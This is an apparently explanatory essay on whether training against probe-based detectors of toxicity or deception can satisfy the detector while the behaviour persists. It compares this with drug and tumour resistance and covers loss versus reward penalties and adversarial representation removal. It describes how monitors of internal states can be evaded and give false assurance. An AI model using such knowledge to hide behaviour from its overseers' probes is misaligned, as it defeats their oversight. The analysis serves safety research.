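# Designing training constraints on a model's internal representations that optimization does not escape: what resistance evolution predicts

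## What does it mean for training to escape a constraint?

Developers add a training constraint on internal representations to prevent some behaviour in an AI model by reading or changing what the model computes internally. Most training looks only at the text a model produces, where behaviour such as deception may leave little trace. But training can also escape a constraint on internal representations, which means that it satisfies the constraint while the behaviour persists in a form the constraint does not detect. Drug resistance arises in a similar way, when a drug kills most of a population of bacteria or viruses and the few surviving variants take over. Biologists know a fair amount about what makes resistance arise quickly, slowly or hardly ever, and some of that knowledge may carry over to the design of constraints.

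Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried a constraint of this kind on a small scale. They started with a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google language model, that had not had the usual training towards acceptable answers. They trained it further on 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments, a large collection of online discussion. Training on such text tends to teach a model to write more of it, so they attached a detector to the model's internals and added a penalty that grew whenever the detector found toxicity. They suggest this could help a developer who trains on an unfiltered scrape of social media and wants the model to learn the information in it but not the abuse.

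### How a penalty reaches the inside of a network

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of interconnected nodes and learns by adjusting the connections between them (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The strengths of those connections are called weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns the numbers it receives for a token into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the patterns in these activations are the model's representations. If the activations for abusive sentences differ in some regular way from those for civil ones, the model represents the difference.

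Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. A language model does badly when it gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A training run repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning continues the process on new data after the model's main training.

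The detector in the toxicity experiment was a linear probe, a small classifier that reads one concept from the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of the probe's weights, b a constant, and p the probability that the concept is present. Fitting a probe means choosing w and b so that p comes out high on examples with the label and low on the others. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) follows the common recipe, which adds a small charge on large values of w. Wehner and Fritz had the model answer 500 toxic comments, let a separate text classifier label each answer as toxic or harmless, and fitted the probe to the activations at layer 20, averaged over the answer.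 Probes are cheap, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that Google already runs them on its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. There the probe only watches. In the toxicity experiment it became part of the training objective:

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

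The penalty is added to the loss with weight λ, and its gradients flow through the probe into the model while the probe itself stays fixed. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the activations is λ·p(1 − p)·w, so the pressure on them always runs along the single direction w and fades as p approaches zero. The penalty doesn't measure whether the text is toxic. The pressure weakens the abuse if the model relies on that direction to write it, but if the model can write the same words with activations that lie elsewhere, the penalty falls without changing the text.

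### Three possible results

After training, the model may have stopped writing toxic answers, as the developer intended. It may instead keep writing them while the probe still detects toxicity in its activations. In that case the penalty was too weak, but the developer can see this and raise λ, clean the data or withhold the model. Or the model may keep writing toxic answers while the probe no longer detects toxicity. This last outcome is the escape, and it can leave the developer worse off than having no constraint, because the low probe reading gives false assurance.

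Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones of the same task. Under Goodhart's law, the model improves on the measure even on new examples, but the measure doesn't fully capture what people care about. A probe score is also an imperfect measure, which is why some safety researchers would keep such tools out of training altogether.

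Telling the three results apart requires measuring both the behaviour and its detectability. To measure the behaviour, Wehner and Fritz counted how many answers to 100 fresh toxic comments the text classifier marked as toxic. To measure detectability, they used the AUC ("area under the curve"). *Exploring the feasibility of olfactory brain–computer interfaces* (2025), a paper from a different field, defines the AUC as the likelihood that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

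The AUC depends only on the order of the probe's scores. If training cuts every score to a tenth of its former value, the AUC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold of, say, 0.5 would never go off again. The developer can fix that by lowering the threshold. A fall in the AUC is more serious because it means the probe's scores separate toxic answers from harmless ones less well.

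Whether training appears to have escaped a constraint also depends on which probe measures it. The probe that supplied the penalty is the least reliable, because training pushed directly against it. Wehner and Fritz therefore also used held-out probes, fitted beforehand but never used in training, and refitted probes, fitted to the finished model's activations. If the training probe fails and the held-out probes still work, the model has evaded one particular probe. If the held-out probes also fail but a refitted probe works, the activations still contain the information in a new place, and a developer who refits a probe will find it. If even refitted probes fail while the model still gives toxic answers, no linear probe on those activations will detect the toxicity.

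All of this works because toxicity appears in the text, where a classifier can detect whether the behaviour remains. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity as a test bed and name deception as the more important case. Deception may have no such independent check, and a developer whose only evidence is that a probe detects no deception cannot tell whether training removed the deception or escaped the constraint.

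### When the penalty sits in the reward

Much of the later training of language models uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring function gives each a reward, and training changes the weights to make high-reward answers more probable. A developer can subtract the probe score from that reward. Unlike a penalty in the loss, this penalty in the reward sends no gradient through the probe, so the update carries no information about which change in the activations would lower the probe score. Training can reinforce an escape only if the model happens to produce an answer that scores better. How often that happens depends on exploration, meaning how widely training samples new behaviour from the model.

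Some designs run the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, which reads the answer written by the model being trained. The copy's activations for a given text stay the same throughout training, so only a change in the text can lower the score.

Reinforcement learning usually comes with a further charge, the KL penalty, for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, most often the model as it was at the start. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lambert gives it as

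D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P is the model in training, Q the reference, and the sum runs over possible answers x. It is zero when the two agree and grows large when P puts substantial probability on answers that Q considered very unlikely. With all the parts in place, the reward for an answer is the task reward, minus λ times the probe score, minus a second constant times the divergence. The KL penalty exists to stop training from exploiting flaws in the reward. It also makes strange answers expensive, and an escape may well require strange answers.

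### Resistance

Resistance in its simplest form starts with a copying error. Pittaccio, Knowles and Wheatley (2026), in *Microbial interactions as key players shaping the emergence and spread*, define the relevant mutations as spontaneous changes that occur randomly in a susceptible population and give an advantage when an antibiotic is present. Such a change may alter the molecule the drug attacks, close the pores it enters through, or make the cell pump more of it out. Selection here means only that the drug kills the cells without the mutation and the survivors' offspring fill the space. The drug does not cause the mutation. Tuberculosis bacteria evolve resistance almost entirely in this way. Many other bacteria can also take up existing resistance genes from their neighbours, which changes the calculations below.

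How soon a resistant cell appears depends on the mutation supply, which is the number of new variants a population produces. Raymond (2019), in *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse*, defines this supply as the mutation rate times the population size. If one cell in a million resists the antibiotic rifampicin, a population of a billion contains about a thousand resistant cells before the first dose.

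Resistance often slows a cell's growth. For example, a cell that closes its pores against a drug also lets in less food. Biologists call this loss of growth, measured when the drug is absent, the fitness cost. It explains why resistant strains sometimes become less common once treatment stops.

When we compare training to the evolution of drug resistance, the constraint corresponds to the drug and escape corresponds to resistance. Exploration corresponds to mutation supply, and lost capability, such as worse prediction of ordinary text, corresponds to fitness cost. This comparison leads to three predictions.

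### Three predictions and what would count against them

Applying several constraints at once should multiply the difficulty of escape. In Raymond's example from biology, if one cell in 10^6 resists rifampicin and one in 10^8 resists a second drug, one in 10^14 resists both, so a population of a billion has about one chance in 100,000 of containing such a cell. This multiplication holds only if the drugs work independently. It fails under cross-resistance, where one genetic change defeats several drugs. For instance, some bacterial enzymes break down many relatives of penicillin. The counterpart in training is behaviour that several detectors all miss.

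Suppose training escapes one probe in 10% of runs and another in 5%. If the escapes are independent, training should escape both in 0.5% of runs. If it instead escapes both in nearly 5%, whatever defeats the harder probe almost always defeats the easier one too, so adding the easier probe gains almost nothing. If training escaped ten probes as quickly as one, that would also count against independence.

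The next prediction is that an escape further from the starting model should take longer to find. Mutational distance is the number of genetic changes between a susceptible organism and the nearest resistant one. *Optimal Antiviral Switching to Minimize Resistance Risk in HIV Therapy* (2011) counts it in single-letter changes to the viral genome and notes that distant mutations are very unlikely to emerge. In the HIV model of *Timing the Emergence of Resistance to Anti-HIV Drugs with Large Genetic Barriers* (2009), the wait for resistance grows from about 12 days when two mutations are necessary to about 100 days when five are. *Multi-step vs. single-step resistance evolution under different drugs, pharmacokinetics, and treatment regimens* (2021) simulated 200 hours of antibiotic treatment, which failed almost every time when one mutation was enough for resistance and almost never when the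 bacteria needed three.

For a network, a designer has to define distance before training starts. It could be how far the activations must move before the probe stops detecting a behaviour that is still there, or how far the output probabilities must move. Without a measure fixed in advance, the prediction can't be tested, because any constraint that lasted could be counted as having a distant escape. Given such a measure, the prediction fails if constraints with distant escapes give way as fast as constraints with near ones. It could also fail in a weaker way. Raymond describes a "stepping stone" route to resistance against one family of antibiotics, in which low doses select for small mutations that make larger ones easier to acquire. A probe penalty that shrinks a little with every small shift in the activations may allow a similar route. The delay might then grow only in proportion to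 the distance, and a designer would gain much less from added distance than the HIV figures suggest.

Finally, an escape that reduces capability should be at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage works differently than in drug resistance. A resistant cell that grows slowly loses out to its rivals when the drug is gone, but under treatment it wins because they are dead. A training constraint usually stays on throughout, so escaping has to be compared with giving up the behaviour. Suppose that both bring the penalty to zero, but escaping raises the rest of the loss by c and giving up the behaviour raises it by d. Escape should then become rarer as c rises above d. In the toxicity experiment d is not zero, because the training text is itself toxic and a model that cannot produce abuse will predict it badly.

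Two findings would count against the third prediction. Models that escaped might do as well on ordinary tests as models that gave up the behaviour, which would mean that escape had little effect on capability from the start. Or escape might reduce capability at first, until a compensatory change, which removes the harm done by resistance but keeps the resistance, restores it. *Simulating the host niche* (2026) describes a well-documented case. The mutation that protects tuberculosis bacteria from rifampicin greatly slows their growth, but further mutations in other genes restore much of it, and the resistant strain persists after treatment ends. Raymond calls fitness costs "unreliable servants" partly for this reason. A test of the prediction therefore has to continue training after the escape appears and measure capability again.

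## Is gradient descent enough like evolution for the comparison to hold?

The three predictions come from populations of cells and viruses that multiply, mutate and die. Gradient descent instead changes the weights of a single model, with no population from which weaker models are eliminated. If the predictions depend on features of evolution that training lacks, they may fail for networks even if they hold for bacteria.

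Arguments from evolution are contested in AI safety. One well-known argument is that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans who use contraception, so training a model towards one goal may produce a model with others. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes a related argument that AI capabilities will jump suddenly because human capabilities did. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Nearly all of that learning was lost when people died until culture let them pass it on, and human abilities then grew rapidly. AI developers don't discard billions of steps of learning like this, so Pope concludes that the human case is no evidence about AI. More generally, Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind an evolutionary outcome, and training lacks that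 mechanism, we should stop citing evolution altogether.

One reply is to compare training to selective breeding instead of natural selection, because a developer chooses the data and the rewards much as a breeder chooses which dogs have puppies. Drug treatment fits this version fairly well, since a doctor chooses the drugs and the doses. But gradient descent doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation, as a breeder does. Pope's test seems right for drug resistance too, and applying it means comparing in detail how gradient descent works and how resistance evolves.

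### Random mutation as a slow form of gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, trained neural networks by mutation and selection, without calculating any gradients. Each step starts with a network whose weights x give a loss U(x), and adds to each weight a small random number ε, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance m². If the loss falls, the change is kept. If the loss rises by ΔU, the change is kept with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise undone. The constant β sets how strict the selection is, and when β is infinite, every change that raises the loss is rejected.

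Whitelam and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small mutations, each weight follows

dxᵢ/dt = −(βm²/2) · ∂U/∂xᵢ + noise

where ∂U/∂xᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βm²/2, plus random jitter.

The proof is a calculation of the average step. The random changes have no preferred direction, so the average step would be zero if the procedure kept all of them. A very small change alters the loss by about ε·∇U, the sum over all weights of each weight's change times its slope. The procedure keeps every change that lowers the loss and discards a fraction β(ε·∇U) of those that raise it. The average step in weight i is therefore −β times the average of εᵢ(ε·∇U), with changes that lower the loss counted as zero. Reversing the sign of every random number turns a change that raises the loss into one that lowers it but leaves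 εᵢ(ε·∇U) the same, so the changes that raise the loss contribute half of the full average. In the full average, the products of different weights' changes average to zero because the changes are independent. This leaves only εᵢ² · ∂U/∂xᵢ, and εᵢ² has an average of m², so the average step is −(βm²/2) · ∂U/∂xᵢ.

Their simulations matched the proof. A network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave. Single runs of mutation and selection wandered around the path that gradient descent took, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. When they repeated the test on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. The two methods no longer matched when they made the mutations a thousand times larger.

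If the loss U includes a probe penalty, mutation and selection would, on average, move the network's activations away from what the probe detects, along the same path as gradient descent. This result holds for a single network that mutates repeatedly, so it doesn't require a population.

It would be much slower, though. When β is infinite, the formulas give an average downhill movement of about 0.4m per proposed mutation, whatever the size of the network. The random movement is about m√(N/2) for a network with N parameters, which is 61m for the 7,489-parameter network and about 22,000m for a billion-parameter model, roughly the size of the one in the toxicity experiment. Gradient descent moves downhill without this random movement.

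The proof also requires mutations with very small effects, and resistance mutations often have large ones. A single mutation can let a bacterium grow in a dose of rifampicin that would otherwise kill it. The equivalence therefore covers a kind of evolution that isn't much like the simplest cases of drug resistance.

### Average resistance follows a weighted gradient

*Price equation captures the role of drug interactions and collateral effects* (Gjini and Wood, 2021) also arrives at a gradient, starting from bacteria exposed to two drugs. It describes each mutant by two scaling factors, s₁ and s₂, which multiply the actual dose of each drug to give the dose the cell effectively experiences. Both equal 1 for an ordinary cell. A mutant with s₁ = 0.2 grows as an ordinary cell would at a fifth of the dose of the first drug. The ordinary strain's growth rates at every combination of doses are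 therefore enough to predict the growth rate g of any mutant.

If mutant i makes up a fraction fᵢ of the population, its share changes as

dfᵢ/dt = fᵢ · (gᵢ − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average growth rate. Mutants that grow faster than average increase their share. It follows that the average of s₁ changes at a rate equal to the covariance between s₁ and growth across the population, which is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If most cells lie close to the average, this simplifies to

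ds̄₁/dt = V₁·G₁ + K·G₂

ds̄₂/dt = K·G₁ + V₂·G₂

G₁ and G₂ are the slopes of the growth rate with respect to s₁ and s₂, and together they form the gradient. V₁, V₂ and K determine how strongly the population responds to each slope. V₁ is the variance of s₁, or how much the cells differ in their resistance to the first drug. If they don't differ, average resistance to that drug can't change, however much it would help. K is the covariance of s₁ and s₂, so it measures cross-resistance. When K is zero and the two variances are equal, the population moves in the direction of the gradient.

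In one of Gjini and Wood's simulated populations, resistance to each drug had a variance of 0.3, and the covariance K between the two resistances was 0.21. If only resistance to the first drug improved growth, resistance to the second would still rise 0.7 times as fast as resistance to the first. In another population, K was −0.15, so selecting only for resistance to the first drug would make the bacteria more sensitive to the second.

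The model was compared with earlier experiments on the bacterium *Enterococcus faecalis* at eleven combinations of the antibiotics tigecycline and ciprofloxacin. With no parameters adjusted to fit the results, it correctly predicted that resistance to ciprofloxacin would fall sharply as the share of tigecycline increased, although it slightly underestimated growth throughout.

This is good evidence that a weighted gradient can describe how average resistance changes once a population contains resistant mutants. The basic model assumes those mutants are present at low frequency from the start. Gjini and Wood also tried a version in which new mutations arise during treatment. Adaptation was slower when doubly resistant cells could come only from singly resistant ones. This is the kind of delay expected from mutational distance, and the simple gradient equation leaves it out.

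Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and treats natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms as cases of one law:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance, and the metric determines how far the system moves in each direction for a given slope. In Gjini and Wood's equations, the metric consists of V₁, V₂ and K. In plain gradient descent, it is the same constant in all directions. Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis". Because the law fits nearly every algorithm, it can't show that drug resistance predicts anything about training in particular, but it helps locate the difference between evolution and gradient descent. A population can move only in directions in which its members already vary, until mutation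 supplies new ones, whereas gradient descent can move in any direction that lowers the loss, without needing existing variation in that direction.

### Where training and evolution differ

Mutations are random, so a small population may go a long time without producing a resistant cell. When the constraint is a penalty in the loss, its gradient gives the direction of escape at every step, which is the way the activations must move to look less toxic. Training therefore doesn't depend on a chance change, and mutation supply has no real counterpart here.

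Gradient descent also responds immediately to very small gains. If a change lowers the probe score from 0.90 to 0.89, training moves further in that direction, whereas a bacterium that is 1% more resistant usually still dies at a high dose. A smoothly varying penalty acts more like the low doses in Raymond's "stepping stone" route. Training can therefore make ten small changes in sequence if each lowers the loss, but has difficulty if some of the intermediate steps raise it.

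A large population of bacteria may include resistant cells before treatment begins. Training usually changes a single model, so any way around the constraint has to develop from that model's starting weights. But a model can't die out as an infection can. Combination therapy works partly because the drugs can clear an infection before a doubly resistant cell appears. A constrained model stays in training until the developer stops, and training can find a way around the constraint at any point before then.

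A single model also has no other model to recombine with, whereas recombination in nature can bring together resistance that arose in different cells. The lack of recombination probably makes little difference, because gradient descent averages the gradients from a batch of training examples into one update. Partial escapes learned from different examples therefore end up in the same weights. Frank compares this averaging to sampling a population.

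These differences suggest that a model should escape a penalty in the loss much more easily than an evolving population escapes a drug. But the differences depend on the gradient passing through the probe, which doesn't happen when the penalty is in the reward.

### Deriving the difference between loss and reward

Suppose that a model writes answer y with probability π(y), and that the probe gives the answer a score p(y). Both depend on the model's weights, which determine what the model writes and also the activations it has while writing. The average probe score is

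J = Σ π(y) · p(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. To see how J responds to a change in the weights, we differentiate it with the product rule:

∇J = Σ p(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇p(y)

Since ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) · ∇log π(y). Both sums then become averages, written E, over the answers the model writes:

∇J = E[ p(y) · ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇p(y) ]

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive this formula for any cost that depends on the weights in both ways. The part with the logarithm can be called the selection term, and descending along it makes low-scoring answers more probable. The part with ∇p(y) can be called the activation term, and descending along it lowers an answer's score without changing the answer. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019)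 describes the first term as reinforcing the samples that led to a lower cost and the second as the weights' direct influence on the cost.

A penalty in the loss uses the activation term. In the toxicity experiment the training text was fixed, so changing the weights couldn't change which comments the model trained on, and the selection term is zero. That leaves ∇p, which by the chain rule equals p(1 − p) · w · ∂h/∂θ, where θ is the model's weights and ∂h/∂θ is how the activations change with them. The penalty affects the text the model later writes only by changing these activations.

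A penalty in the reward uses only the selection term. The training program records the probe score as an ordinary number and subtracts it from the reward. The average update is then proportional to

E[ (R(y) − λ·p(y) − baseline) · ∇log π(y) ]

where R(y) is the task reward and the baseline is typically the average reward, which reduces noise without changing the average update. The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more probable. The probe score affects how far the weights move in that direction, but it doesn't change the direction, and the probe's own weights w appear nowhere in the formula.

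Suppose the model writes four abusive answers to a prompt, all with the same task reward and a probe score of 0.9. With a penalty in the reward, every answer is exactly average, so the multiplier is zero and the weights don't change. With a penalty in the loss, the same answers produce a gradient of λ · 0.9 · 0.1 · w on the activations, and training starts to move the activations toward lower probe scores. If one of the four answers scores 0.3 instead, the penalty in the reward makes that answer more probable and the other three less so. The answer may have scored 0.3 because it was more polite, or because it was just as abusive but the probe missed its activations. The update is the same in both cases. In this respect the penalty works like a drug, which favors any cell that can survive it, whatever the reason.

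*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used a probe's score as the reward for training a model that writes training tasks. A probe could classify new examples well and still be almost useless for training if it gave nearly the same reward to every task the model sampled. The remedy was to measure the variance of the reward as well as the probe's accuracy. Likewise, in Gjini and Wood's equations, selection changes nothing when the variance is zero.

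Even without the activation term, an update that makes an answer more probable also changes the activations, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. The formula doesn't direct these changes toward activations the probe misses, but over a long training run they may accidentally stop it from detecting abusive answers. The penalty would then no longer make those answers less probable. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* did, prevents this.

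### How closely selection among answers resembles evolution

Gjini and Wood's equation for the share of each mutant is known in evolutionary game theory as the replicator equation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared it with the policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning. If A(y) is the reward of an answer minus the average reward, the replicator equation is

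dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y)

Under the policy gradient, a model that gives each answer its own adjustable score and converts the scores to probabilities follows

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · [ π(y)·A(y) − Σ π(z)²·A(z) ]

where the sum runs over all answers z. The important difference is the extra π(y) in front of A(y), which makes rare answers spread more slowly. A resistant cell multiplies at its own rate however rare it is. An escape that makes up one answer in a thousand would at first spread hundreds of times more slowly under the policy gradient than under the replicator equation with the same advantage. A penalty in the reward might therefore hold for longer than the comparison with drugs suggests.

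The size of this effect depends on the algorithm. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, gives the replicator equation exactly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds a counterpart to mutation, a bonus for keeping the model's answers varied. Both resemblances to evolution are in the equations, so they meet Pope's demand for a shared mechanism better than most evolution analogies do.

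But these equations treat every answer as separate, whereas a language model's answers all depend on the same weights. Making one answer more probable also makes similar answers more probable, including some the model has never written. Surviving bacteria can make unrelated neighbours resistant only by passing them genes. Training might therefore produce an escape with fewer samples than the equations imply.

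The calculation that only one cell in 10^14 resists two drugs is about how long a rare variant takes to appear. It could plausibly apply to penalties in the reward, where training also has to wait for the model to produce a rare answer. For penalties in the loss, it matters more whether the loss keeps falling along a path from the starting activations to ones the probe doesn't detect.

### An early escape from a trained detector

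Researchers saw training escape a detector of this kind years before anyone proposed using probes against deception in large language models. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to read tweets and predict whether their emojis were positive or negative. They wanted its internal representation to carry no information about the tweet author's race, which was inferred in their dataset from location and word use. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict race from the representation, and the network was trained to make it fail. The gradient ran through the detector, as it does with a penalty in the loss. Unlike the fixed probe in the toxicity experiment, the adversary kept learning throughout training.

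The two groups were equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about that level and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier with the same design on the finished representations of the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets left out of the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. With a network trained without an adversary, accuracy had been 64.5%. Going by the results on the same tweets, adversarial training removed a little over half of the recoverable information and left the rest in a form the adversary was not using.

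The pattern held for other attributes. When the network's task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50%, while fresh classifiers recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. These accuracies are modest, but the adversary's score did not reveal that the attributes were still recoverable. In the terms used for the toxicity experiment, the adversary was a training detector that failed, and the fresh classifiers were refitted detectors that worked.

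Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the network had only memorised how to hide race in its training tweets, and found that a newly trained classifier could recover race from those tweets too. They traced part of the leak to rare words, which may have received too few updates to lose their association with one group. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) offers a more general explanation. It describes a case where a network that keeps the unwanted feature does exactly as well against the adversary as one that has lost it, and better on its main task, so its combined loss is lower. Escape should be most common in cases like this, where removing the feature hurts the main task but hiding it does not.

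In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps when they tested six adversarial methods for hiding gender and identity in motion-sensor data while preserving information about the person's activity. They used a normalised accuracy score on which lower values mean better hiding. For gender, the methods scored 0% to 18% against the adversaries they had trained with, and 56% to 66% against a newly trained classifier. The methods alter the data rather than a network's hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues were arguing for their own replacement. Still, all six failed in the way Elazar and Goldberg had described.

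Elazar and Goldberg also tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger or giving it more weight in the loss. These changes reduced the leak in some settings and increased it in others, but none stopped it completely. They then used several adversaries at once, which is the closest of their attempts to combination therapy, although the adversaries differed only in their random starting weights. In the emoji task, when the network was trained against two adversaries, the fresh classifier recovered race with 57.4% accuracy, slightly more than with one adversary. With five, accuracy was 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

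## When do drug combinations stop resistance, and when do they fail?

Elazar and Goldberg gained little by training against several adversaries at once, but doctors have had much more success combining drugs. Combinations have been the standard treatment for tuberculosis for more than 70 years (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024, *The many dimensions of combination therapy*), and Raymond counts HIV as another clear success. The usual explanation is that the probabilities of resistance to each drug multiply, which is why only one cell in 10^14 was resistant to both drugs in the rifampicin example.

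Woods and Read (2023), in *Combination antimicrobial therapy to manage resistance*, add that combinations can also limit resistance by killing more bacteria, which leaves fewer to mutate. In tuberculosis, for example, isoniazid works best on growing bacteria, pyrazinamide on those in acidic surroundings and rifampicin on those coming out of dormancy. This part of the benefit doesn't depend on multiplying the probabilities of resistance to each drug, and it has no obvious counterpart in training.

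### Counting resistant cells in a tumour

Cancer is a good case for studying the multiplication by itself, because tumour cells become resistant mainly through their own mutations. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (Bozic, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) models a tumour that grows from a single cell. Cells divide at rate b = 0.14 per day and die at rate d = 0.13 per day, so the tumour grows by about 1% a day, as untreated melanomas did in the study's data. Each division has a chance u = 10^-9 of producing any particular mutation. Of the possible mutations, n₁ give resistance to drug 1 only, n₂ to drug 2 only, and n₁₂ to both.

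When the tumour reaches M cells, the expected number that resist both drugs is about

X ≈ M · (n₁₂·μ + n₁·n₂·μ²), where μ = (u/s) · log(M·s)

Here s = 1 − d/b, or about 0.071, is the probability that a single cell's descendants survive rather than die out by chance. The logarithm is natural, and the formula omits a small term in n₁₂·μ².

μ is the chance that a cell in the full-grown tumour carries one particular mutation. A tumour takes about log(M·s)/(b − d) days to reach M cells, or 2,040 days for 10^10 cells. A cell's line of ancestors goes through about 285 divisions in that time. The mutation has a 10^-9 chance of arising at each division, so μ is about 2.9 × 10^-7. A cell resists drug 1 with probability n₁·μ and drug 2 with probability n₂·μ. Multiplying these probabilities gives the μ² term. The cross-resistance term contains μ only once because one mutation is enough to resist both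 drugs.

Earlier studies suggest that about 50 different mutations can defeat a typical targeted cancer drug. With 50 for each drug, there are 2,500 pairs of mutations that defeat two drugs, but a tumour of 10^10 cells contains only about two cells that resist both, compared with about 140,000 that resist drug 1. Each further independent drug would divide the number of fully resistant cells by about 70,000. But if a single mutation defeats both drugs, the tumour contains about 2,900 doubly resistant cells. Bozic and colleagues found that triple therapy also fails if one mutation defeats all three drugs. This suggests that when a developer combines several probes, one shared blind spot could matter more than the number of probes.

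Bozic and colleagues applied the model to 22 patients with advanced pancreatic, bowel or skin cancer, using the size of every tumour visible on their scans. They calculated the probability that treatment would fail to clear all of a patient's tumours. Four of the patients show the range:

| Patient | Tumour cells | One drug | Two drugs, one shared mutation | Two drugs, no shared mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
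| Pancreas, 18 metastases | 2.6 × 10^11 | 100% | 100% | 28.3% |
| Colon, 14 metastases | 5.4 × 10^10 | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| Melanoma, 9 metastases | 1.8 × 10^10 | 100% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Pancreas, 1 metastasis | 8.5 × 10^8 | 100% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

In predictions for 22 patients' tumours treated with hypothetical drugs, a single drug fails in every patient. Two drugs give eight of the patients a better than 95% chance of cure if no single mutation confers resistance to both. If one mutation does, only the three patients with the smallest tumour burdens have any noticeable chance. The predictions also depend on how fast cells turn over. If cells divide about once a day but the tumour grows no faster, each lineage goes through many more divisions, and two drugs with no shared resistance mutation would fail in 37% of the patients.

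The average number of resistant cells can exaggerate the danger for small tumours, because much of that average comes from a few tumours in which the mutation happened early and the mutant cells had time to multiply. By the formula, a tumour of a billion cells contains about 250 cross-resistant cells on average, yet the combination cured 26% of such tumours in simulations. That cure rate is the product of the 37% chance that no lasting cross-resistant lineage arises before treatment and the 72% chance that none arises during it. Treating early therefore helps even when a single mutation can make cells resistant to all the drugs, and this is also part of the reason vaccines tend to outlast drugs.

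Bozic and colleagues also simulated the common practice of starting drug 2 only after the tumour has grown back. This never worked, whereas giving both drugs from the start cured 99.9% of billion-cell tumours when no single mutation made cells resistant to both. By the time the tumour returns, nearly all of its cells resist drug 1, so drug 2 is in effect working alone, and thousands of those cells already resist it too.

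Fitness costs affected the outcome less than whether a single mutation could confer resistance to both drugs. When each resistance mutation reduced a cell's net growth rate by 10%, the failure rate for two drugs in a tumour of 10^11 cells fell from 12% to 6%. If one mutation conferred resistance to both drugs, the same tumour remained incurable despite this cost.

### When switching drugs works better

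Cross-resistance can also be partial. Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* by simulating about a million cancer cells individually. Evolutionary rescue occurs when a shrinking population acquires resistance in time to avoid extinction. The researchers compared giving two drugs together with switching from drug 1 to drug 2 around the time the population is smallest. Without cross-resistance, the combination did better even when the switching treatment used much stronger doses.

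They then made a tenth of the resistance mutations protect against both drugs with strength c, where 0 means no protection and 1 means full protection. A cell with only such a mutation survives a cycle with probability

0.8 · [1 − D₁·(1 − c)] · [1 − D₂·(1 − c)]

D₁ and D₂ are the fractions of sensitive cells that each drug kills per cycle, and the 0.8 allows for ordinary cell death. Every cell divides once per cycle, so a group of cells grows if more than half survive. With c = 0.5 and D₁ = D₂ = 0.4, the cross-resistant cells have a survival probability of 0.512 and slowly multiply. With drug 1 alone at D₁ = 0.8, their survival probability is 0.48 and they slowly decline, while cells with full resistance to drug 1 take over. When treatment switches to drug 2, few cells that can withstand it remain.

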